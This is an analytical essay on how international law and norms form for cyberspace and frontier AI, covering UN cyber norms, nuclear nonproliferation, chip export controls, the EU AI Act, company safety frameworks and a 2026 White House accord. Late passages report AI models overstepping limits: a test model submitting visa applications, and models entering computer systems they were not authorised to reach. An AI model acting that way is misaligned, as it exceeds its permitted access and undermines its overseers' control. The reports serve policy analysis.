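Since 2004 the UN has mostly discussed cyber rules in small groups of government experts. In 2013 one of these groups agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. In July 2015 another, with experts from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour. For example, states should not attack one another's computer emergency response teams, which deal with security incidents, and should help other states whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if asked. The General Assembly agreed without a vote to call on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

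The norms have wide support, but the experts described them as voluntary and non-binding, so following them is not evidence that a state believes it is legally bound. Some of the norms are also more limited than they look. Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not intentionally damage such infrastructure through activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". The norm therefore rules out only attacks that the law already prohibits, and it does not specify which attacks those are.

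Under another norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. This seems weaker than existing law, because the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that every state has an obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. The experts did not mean to repeal existing law, but calling the norm voluntary made it easier for a government to argue that no such duty applies to computers.

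The next group, with experts from 25 states, broke down in June 2017 when its members could not agree on how to describe the law of self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict in cyberspace. Countermeasures are otherwise illegal acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and let powerful states justify using force. In an article that month, Schmitt and Vihul blamed the failure on politics. Cuba is not a leading cyber power, so its resistance shows that weaker states can also keep the law unsettled when they expect a clearer rule to favour powerful states.

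In 2018 the General Assembly set up both another small group, proposed by the United States, and a working group open to every UN member, proposed by Russia. Both reached agreement in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second open working group met from 2021 until July 2025, when it adopted its final report by consensus. The group agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to continue the discussions, but it did not turn the norms into law.

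The Global Mechanism is open to all UN members and is meant to hold a full meeting every year and a review conference every five years. It has one thematic group for specific cyber threats and challenges and another for helping countries build capacity, but none devoted to international law. As of December 2026, it is still in its first year, and nothing it has adopted binds any state. It decides by consensus, so any member, including each of the leading cyber powers, can block a decision.

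A permanent forum could still help custom form, because it gives governments a regular occasion to state their legal views in public. Schmitt made a similar point in *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020), ranking the working group's February 2020 discussion among the most noteworthy statements on the subject. What governments say at the mechanism's meetings may therefore matter more than the texts they agree on.

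### Whether sovereignty is a rule

Suppose one state breaks into another's foreign ministry network and copies its files. Nothing stops working and nobody is hurt. If sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, is a rule that applies to cyber operations, the intrusion may be illegal. The victim could then demand that the intruder stop, claim reparation and perhaps take countermeasures. If sovereignty is only a principle underlying other rules, the victim has to find one of those rules that the intruder broke. The most likely one is the ban on intervention, but copying files would rarely violate it, because the ban covers only coercion in matters that the victim has a right to decide for itself.

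The 2017 *Tallinn Manual* treated sovereignty as a rule, though its experts disagreed about whether operations that only deleted data or temporarily disabled a system would violate it. Britain rejected the rule in May 2018, when its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in a speech that he was "not persuaded" that a specific prohibition for cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervention, could currently be drawn from the general principle of sovereignty.

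The United States has been less definite. In a 1999 legal assessment, the Defense Department said that an unauthorised electronic intrusion might well come to be regarded as a violation of the victim's sovereignty. Efrony and Shany point out that a January 2017 memorandum from the department's top lawyer is hard to reconcile with that view. By then the United States had become far more capable, and the new position suits a state that wants to operate in foreign networks. That is a reason to be cautious about treating the position as disinterested evidence of the law, though it does not prove that the lawyers were insincere.

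France took almost the opposite view from Britain in a 2019 report from its Ministry of the Armies. Published positions now differ considerably on the foreign ministry example:

| Position | View of sovereignty in cyberspace | Would copying the files be illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | No specific rule | Not on this ground |
| US Defense Department, 2020 | Not enough practice for a general ban on operations without consent | Probably not |
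| Netherlands, 2019 | A binding rule whose exact limits are unsettled | Unclear |
| France, 2019 | State intrusion into French systems may be a breach | Quite possibly |
| African Union, 2024 | A binding rule with no minimum level of harm | Yes |

The best argument for the British view is that states have always spied on one another and have seldom treated spying as a breach of international law in itself. A strict rule of sovereignty would make much ordinary espionage illegal, even though most governments that can spy do so. Britain also says the ban on intervention covers the worst cases, and in 2022 Wright's successor Suella Braverman gave examples from energy, medical care, the economy and elections.

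The main objection to Britain's position is that states already have to respect each other's territory, and a new way of entering it does not obviously need a new rule. If Britain thinks that computer networks are an exception, it should have to show that other states accept the exception, instead of asking for proof that a rule covers networks. The dispute over nuclear weapons also depended largely on what existing law covered.

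The objection is persuasive for operations that cause damage inside another country, but less so for copying files, where Britain can rely on some state practice from the history of espionage.

Britain's position has kept the law unsettled because the United States has also avoided endorsing a general rule, and the states that do endorse one disagree about how much interference breaks it. A capable state can therefore spend a long time conducting operations that France and the Netherlands would judge differently. If every other state agreed on a clear rule, Britain would gain little from its position, since it could at most claim to be a persistent objector.

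Capable states also disagree among themselves. China has strongly defended sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace, but other governments have repeatedly accused it of breaking into their networks, which it usually denies. Such denials would normally count in favour of the rule, but governments also deny spying for diplomatic reasons.

### States with less capability publish their views

States that cannot match these operations can still express their legal views, and over thirty states have published national positions. Costa Rica, which has no army, published one in 2023 that treats sovereignty as a binding rule. The year before, criminals had disabled so many of its government's computer systems that it declared a national emergency.

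The broadest position came from the African Union, whose Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace in January 2024 on behalf of 55 member states, 54 of them UN members. The Council stated that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, and expressly rejected the idea that the access must cause a minimum amount of harm to be so.

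The International Law Commission says that states may express their legal views individually or jointly, so the common position is evidence of what more than a quarter of the UN's members accept as law. A common position also lets many governments share the legal work, and a powerful country would find it harder to punish 55 states for a statement than to punish one.

Secrecy helps these states too. Because most cyber operations are secret, they cannot count as practice, and public statements make up an unusually large share of the available evidence. A state with no offensive capability can make as many statements as a state with thousands of hackers. The American claim that experience produces practice of greater quantity and quality is weak when the experience is classified.

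But the African Union's rule is so broad that states probably break it every day. The rule can survive these breaches only if African governments object on legal grounds when an intrusion comes to light, which can be difficult. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that data from the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had been sent to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and the head of the African Union's commission also dismissed it.

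Six years later, the African Union's members said in a common position that unauthorised access of that kind is illegal, without accusing anyone. Stating a rule in advance is much less politically risky for a government than protesting against a major lender or trading partner. The position will be much stronger evidence of custom, though, if members cite it explicitly after an actual intrusion.

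## How a small group starts a rule and makes others follow

Any group of states can announce a rule, as the African Union did for cyberspace. Whether other governments follow it depends largely on what they would gain by complying and lose by refusing. Three or four capable states may find it easier to keep a rule among themselves than 193 would. If they also control something others need, they can supply it only to those that follow the rule.

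### Four explanations of apparent custom

In 1999 the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that much of what lawyers call custom is only self-interest. When states behave alike, they thought, one of four explanations accounts for it:

- Coincidence of interest: each state does what it would have done anyway. The American silence about Sputnik, which suited American plans for spy satellites, is an example.
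- Coercion: a strong state makes weaker ones go along. Britain's searches of neutral convoys are an example.
- Cooperation: each state could gain by cheating once, but would lose more when others retaliated. A government might learn a lot by raiding a foreign embassy, but it has embassies abroad too.
- Coordination: states need a common rule and care much less about which one they choose. Satellite operators, for example, need to stay off one another's radio frequencies.

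Goldsmith and Posner tested these explanations on neutrality in war, diplomatic immunity and maritime jurisdiction. They thought states mostly cooperated and coordinated in pairs, so a rule that looks universal may be many similar two-state arrangements. They doubted that a large group could sustain a rule by threatening to punish states that cheat.

The main objection is that this leaves no room for legal obligation, because if interests fully explain what states do, *opinio juris* adds nothing to the explanation. George Norman and Joel Trachtman, in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005), reply that Goldsmith and Posner offer a false choice between law and self-interest. Their model assumes that states act only on their interests. If law is defined as separate from those interests, it cannot motivate states, but this conclusion follows from the definition, not from evidence about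 how states behave.

On their account, a legal rule changes what is in a state's interest. It defines what counts as cheating, brings standard legal consequences, and ties the new rule to the rest of international law, so that a breach puts more at risk. *Opinio juris* is the intention to propose or accept a rule that has these effects, which states do not have when they roll out red carpets.

This reply persuasively shows that law could affect what states do, but a model cannot show how often it does. Norman and Trachtman also accept that law has little effect where states' interests simply coincide or one state coerces another. The four explanations therefore still help in judging how much the capability holders' compliance proves.

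### A promise between two states

Suppose two states promise to test their most dangerous AI models before release. Testing causes delay, so each state would do best by skipping the tests while the other runs them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

Let T = 5 be what a state gets by cheating while the other keeps its promise, R = 3 what each gets if both keep the promise, and P = 1 what each gets if both cheat. A state that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets 0. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

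Repetition can change this. Suppose each state keeps the promise until the other breaks it, and after that never cooperates again. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. It is low if a government is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. The calculation is short:

1. Keeping the promise in every round is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ).
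2. Cheating brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ).
3. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating if δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the promise fails.

### Why small numbers help

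The number of states does not appear in that formula, but it matters partly because more states mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each state is wrongly seen to cheat in 2% of rounds, independently of the others, and everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone seems to have cheated. With *n* states, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Actors | Chance of a false alarm per round | Average wait for the first one |
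|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 17 rounds |
| 10 | 18% | 5 to 6 rounds |
| 30 | 45% | 2 rounds |
| 193 | 98% | 1 round |

If each actor makes errors at the same rate, an agreement among three should last about eight times as long as one among thirty. The group of three can also investigate an accusation more easily before acting on it.

The figures, however, depend on the harsh assumption that one suspected breach ends cooperation for everybody. Norman and Trachtman assume instead that only the injured state retaliates, and only against the state that injured it. A false alarm would then damage only one relationship. They point out that joint punishment deters cheating more strongly, but it also lets a single mistake do more harm. A large group can reduce this problem by forgiving a first offence or asking a trusted third party to check the facts.

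Larger groups have advantages too. A technical standard becomes more useful to each user as more states adopt it. A small group can keep a costly promise only while no outsider can take its members' customers. If three AI developers delay their models for testing and a fourth company can match those models within a few months, the three may soon stop delaying theirs.

States also deal with one another on many subjects at once, which can sustain a promise that would fail on its own. A government tempted to break a promise on testing has to consider how the other side might respond on trade or visas.

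### What the model leaves out

The most important omission for AI is rivalry. In the example, each state wants a high score for itself and does not care what the other gets. If each instead cared only about the gap between their scores, cheating alone would still be worth 5, but mutual restraint and mutual cheating would both be worth 0, because neither puts a state ahead. The threshold would rise to (5−0)/(5−0), or 1. Punishment would no longer deter cheating, because it would leave the two states level, just as cooperation does. No government cares only about the gap, but the closer two rivals come to that, the less repetition helps to sustain cooperation.

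A large enough prize has a similar effect. If being the only one to cheat is worth 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. A government that believes the winner of an AI race will be able to dictate terms afterwards may not expect any later rounds in which others could retaliate.

Secret breaches also make cooperation harder to sustain. Norman and Trachtman assume perfect information, which is reasonable for border incidents but much less so for cyber operations or unpublished AI models. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the original payoffs and a breach that stays hidden for five rounds, the discount factor must be at least 0.87. Better monitoring lowers this threshold, so it can help sustain an agreement as much as greater patience can.

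States may also comply for reasons other than fear of punishment. In *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten argue that a state may keep a customary rule because breaking it would set a precedent against a norm the state values. This concern should be stronger when few states have the technology, because each state's conduct is then a larger share of all the relevant practice. A breach by one of three states is harder to dismiss as an exception than a breach by one of 193.

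The calculation doesn't require the rule to benefit anyone outside the group. Norman and Trachtman borrowed part of their model from economists who study how competing firms collude, and a price-fixing cartel satisfies the same condition as a safety agreement.

### How a norm spreads

A repeated game can explain why a few states keep a rule, but not why a hundred others adopt it. In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how norms spread, describing a life cycle with three stages. Such norms may or may not be legally binding.

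A norm emerges when committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, the Geneva businessman who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found the Red Cross. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and spreads in a "cascade". More governments then join partly because others have, seeking legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

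Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it in the eight decades before 1930, and about 48 more did in the next two decades. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were among the first, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so a norm can start without a great power.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They admitted that nobody had a theory of why it happens or could predict when. They also thought that some states matter more than others, and called a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it or if its moral standing influences others. The concept resembles that of a specially affected state, but it is a prediction about influence and gives no state any legal privilege.

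The campaign against anti-personnel landmines won over both kinds of critical state. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which had made such mines, came out in favour that year, and so did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. By December more than 120 states had signed the treaty, though the United States had refused. Russia, also a critical state, never joined either. Its absence did little to slow the ban's spread, but it later gave members a reason to leave. By early 2026 five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) had left, citing the threat from Russia.

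The one-third threshold fits the nuclear prohibition treaty less well, because more than a third of states have joined but no nuclear-armed state has. When a norm is meant to restrain a particular capability, every state with that capability is critical, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Support from more of the other states may increase the pressure on these holders, but it is a poor guide to whether they will accept the norm.

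### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of a few states that held a technology starting a rule that nearly everyone else then accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, presented identical drafts to it in August 1967. The General Assembly endorsed the final text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty came into force in 1970.

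The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and no other state can qualify without an amendment. All five must approve any amendment, so the treaty gives them a written veto, which customary law has never clearly done.

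The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The superpowers' 1967 drafts had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for a binding article and got one, though without a deadline. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice read the article as a duty to conclude the negotiations. The arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, but none of the five has given up its weapons.

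At least three of Goldsmith and Posner's four explanations apply here, though coordination may not. The superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others. They also pressured their allies, and the United States could offer countries such as West Germany and Japan its protection as a substitute for their own nuclear arsenals.

Many of the about 190 states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not want the bomb as long as their neighbours went without it, and the treaty's inspections gave them some assurance of that. Coercion therefore does not explain why so many joined. These states were making a bargain with one another as well as with the nuclear powers, which helps explain why the treaty has lasted even though the nuclear powers have not fulfilled their disarmament promise.

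The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty spread even though some states with nuclear weapons stayed out. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty could not stop a determined state outside it, so its supporters needed another kind of pressure.

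### Export terms that outsiders had to meet

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India had never joined it. The following year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

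Nuclear suppliers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each wanted the others to impose strict conditions on buyers, but could win business by offering easier ones. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs as well as fuel. France planned to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, but later dropped both deals. Because there were only a few suppliers, each could see most of what the others were selling.

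The group's 1978 guidelines required buyers to promise not to use the supplied items for explosives, to accept inspection of the items, and to pass them on only under the same conditions. In 1992 the members also began requiring non-nuclear states to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities before a member would sell them a reactor or fuel. The guidelines are not binding under international law, but each member applies them through its own export laws. Buyers therefore had to meet terms they had no part in writing, whether or not they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

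Pressure of this kind can change how states act without creating customary law. Buyers accepted inspections to get reactors, and the suppliers did not say that the law required them to ask for inspections.

In 2008 the suppliers waived the condition for India, which allowed members to sell to the country whose first test had led to the group's creation. India had tested again in 1998 and still refused inspection of its military sites. The United States wanted closer relations with India and had agreed in 2005 to work for civil nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its halt on testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to object, and they gave way under heavy American lobbying.

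The waiver brought more of India's reactors under inspection, as its supporters said, but it also showed that a country with a large market and a powerful friend could win an exemption. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China still supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them. Because few governments have to agree, a small group can tighten its terms quickly, but it can also make an exception for one country.

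The nuclear powers have also made rules more directly, through the UN Security Council, where five of them hold permanent seats. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to keep effective export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council's fifteen members thus bound the whole UN without waiting for custom to form. A similar resolution on AI would require at least that neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

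### Chips as a lever on AI

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to reactor fuel. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Since November 2023, sales to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even when the buyer is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May.

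Chinese companies could still rent the chips remotely from foreign data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold, given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a leading developer uses a million or more. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

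The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. This is coercion in Goldsmith and Posner's sense, aimed at third countries as well as China.

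The nuclear suppliers asked buyers to accept inspections, whereas the chip rules depend mainly on where a customer has its headquarters. A Chinese company cannot change that by testing its models more carefully, so the controls can slow a rival but do not give it a standard of conduct to meet. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was somewhat closer to the nuclear model, because it gave countries and companies better access to chips if they accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

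American policy toward China itself has also changed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended a presumption against selling China the Nvidia H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, and introduced case-by-case review. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. A trade truce seems to have weakened enforcement in this case, although Norman and Trachtman argue that links between issues can support a rule.

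The United States also depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. ABC News reports that one Senate bill would compel such allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. An agreed group of suppliers would be harder for any one government to abandon. The group would also have to decide what a buyer must do to qualify, which Washington has mostly avoided so far.

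### The EU market as a lever on AI

The European Union builds few of the most capable models, but it has about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

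| | US chip controls | Access to the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| What a company can lose | Chips and rented computing power | European customers |
| How it can qualify | Mainly by having the right headquarters, or by obtaining a licence | By meeting the Act's duties |
| Main way to avoid the rule | Smuggling, or chips made elsewhere | Keeping a product out of Europe |

The EU's leverage is better suited to spreading a rule about conduct, because an American and a Chinese developer can both comply by doing the same things. Companies often apply a strict EU rule everywhere because running separate versions would cost more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." This is plausible for safety testing, since a developer that has evaluated a model for Europe has little reason to ignore the results elsewhere.

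The EU's AI Act is less likely to set a worldwide standard for release decisions, which a company can make country by country. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model that handled both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Act also has less control over models that developers use only internally, although these may be more capable than any on sale.

Even if every leading developer followed the Act worldwide, a customary rule would still depend on what other governments did. The EU's dependence on American technology limits its influence over them. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, so the United States can use such measures to counter the EU's influence.

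## When the capability belongs to companies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and launched the first satellites, so their conduct was state practice. Private companies build frontier AI, and they decide how to test a model, when to release it and which outsiders may inspect it, often without any law governing those decisions. Their decisions can still become binding rules, but only if a government, a court or a customer adopts them.

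### What a company's conduct counts for

Under Conclusion 4(3) of the International Law Commission's text on customary international law, the conduct of companies is not practice that forms customary law. The commentary lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct is "neither creative nor expressive" of it. Even if every leading developer tested every model for twenty years in the sincere belief that international law required it, that alone would not create a customary rule.

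Company conduct can matter indirectly, to the extent that states "have endorsed or reacted to" it. For example, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the first "action" of the White House's new AI task force (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October the task force was telling developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That instruction was state practice, unlike Anthropic's handling of the incident, because the Commission counts "administrative guidance to the private sector" as conduct of the state. But it is weak evidence of custom, since it does not appear to rest on any claim about international law.

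State-owned developers are harder to classify. The Commission asks whether the developer is an organ of the state under that state's own law. If it is, even its commercial activities count as state practice, such as a government laboratory training and selling a model. A company whose shares the state owns is usually a separate legal person. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the Commission took the view that ownership alone does not make a company's acts the acts of the state. Those articles cover responsibility for breaches rather than how custom forms, but they are the closest guide available. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 and belongs to a government research council, could be classified either way.

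A private company's conduct also counts as the state's when the law has given the company governmental powers and it is using them. A firm that runs a prison is the usual example. In AI, the most likely candidate is an evaluator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. If a statute gave those bodies real governmental powers, their decisions could count as state practice. A developer that tests its own model exercises no such powers, even if many people depend on the result.

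The 2001 articles also treat whatever a company does on a state's instructions as an act of that state. The conclusions on custom contain no such rule, but this may not matter much, because giving the instruction is itself an act of the state. Other governments do have to know about the instruction, however. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules stayed confidential, which annoyed smaller labs. Foreign governments cannot accept or oppose rules that are kept secret from them, just as they cannot accept or oppose a secret cyber operation.

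### From safety frameworks to statutes

A company practice becomes binding most directly when a legislature copies it. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish one by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

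About a dozen companies had published a framework or a draft within a year. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and didn't finish it until August, but faced no penalty. The commitments are still voluntary, and no institution is responsible for judging whether companies have kept them. But the frameworks became similar enough for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to catalogue their common elements. This similarity made it easier for legislators to require every large developer to do what several were already doing.

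California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a developer above the revenue threshold.

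SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, but the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. Violating the framework is illegal, but the developer can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated changes that made it similar to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

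Both statutes count as conduct of the United States for the purposes of custom, because the Commission includes the organs of a "territorial unit" such as California. But it usually gives more weight to the central government, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign government that wanted to cite SB 53 as the American position would have to explain why that order did not outweigh it.

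### A regulator that accepts a promise as proof

Regulators can also give a voluntary standard legal effect by accepting adherence to it as evidence that a company has obeyed a binding rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works this way under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants, including the developers, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and draws heavily on frameworks that companies had already written. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for these models, with some exceptions.

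Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in August 2025.

Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act, so it has to satisfy the regulator in some other way. When the European Commission sets a fine for a company that signed, it can take the company's commitments under the code into account. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The code gives companies a convenient way to meet a duty they already have, which probably explains why so many accepted it.

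| Instrument | What it adds for a frontier developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A promise to publish a safety framework and respect its limits | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary, but linked to duties that carry fines |
| California's SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | In force |
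| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Courts and customers

If an AI model helps someone cause serious harm, the victims may sue the developer for negligence. The court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and other developers' practices are evidence of what care is reasonable.

American courts have long held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and available precaution.

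By the same reasoning, one careful AI developer's practice could become a standard for the others. If Anthropic can test whether its models help with biological weapons, a rival would find it harder to argue that such tests are impractical. Ball also expects the leading companies' practices to become a benchmark, because those companies are ahead in capability, market share and resources.

However, a detailed safety framework gives a plaintiff a list of precautions to check, so a developer's lawyers may prefer a vague one. Ball's answer is to protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models if it chooses to submit to a private certifier and meets a heightened standard of care. Several certifiers would compete under government supervision.

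That would reward a company for accepting a demanding standard. But it would also reduce the pressure from lawsuits, and a company choosing among competing certifiers has an obvious reason to pick a lenient one. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards. The proposal would work only if the government were willing to revoke a bad certifier's authority, even though the certifier's clients would be the most powerful companies in the industry.

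Customers can make a practice binding faster than courts can, because a contract needs only two parties to agree. A bank that buys access to a model can require an outside audit and sue if the developer does not arrange one. A government can do the same on a much larger scale. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would apparently make safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this gate, like the third-party audits in the same plan, has prerequisites the blueprint does not state. For example, an official who wants to buy only audited models needs to know what counts as an audit.

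Buyers can also use contracts to remove restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. A developer can enforce its own rules much more easily against small customers than against its home government.

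### The Accord of September 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached computer systems they were not supposed to enter, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei promised that Anthropic would provide this access without waiting for the others. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would provide it too.

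On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (called SpaceX in the reports from December) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", but the Accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the task force set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December.

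| Commitment | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure they do not break into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To obtain an independent assessment of the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
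| Independent board committee | To oversee the other three and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also leaves the companies to define their own "minimum internal standards". A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an auditor who had barely started.

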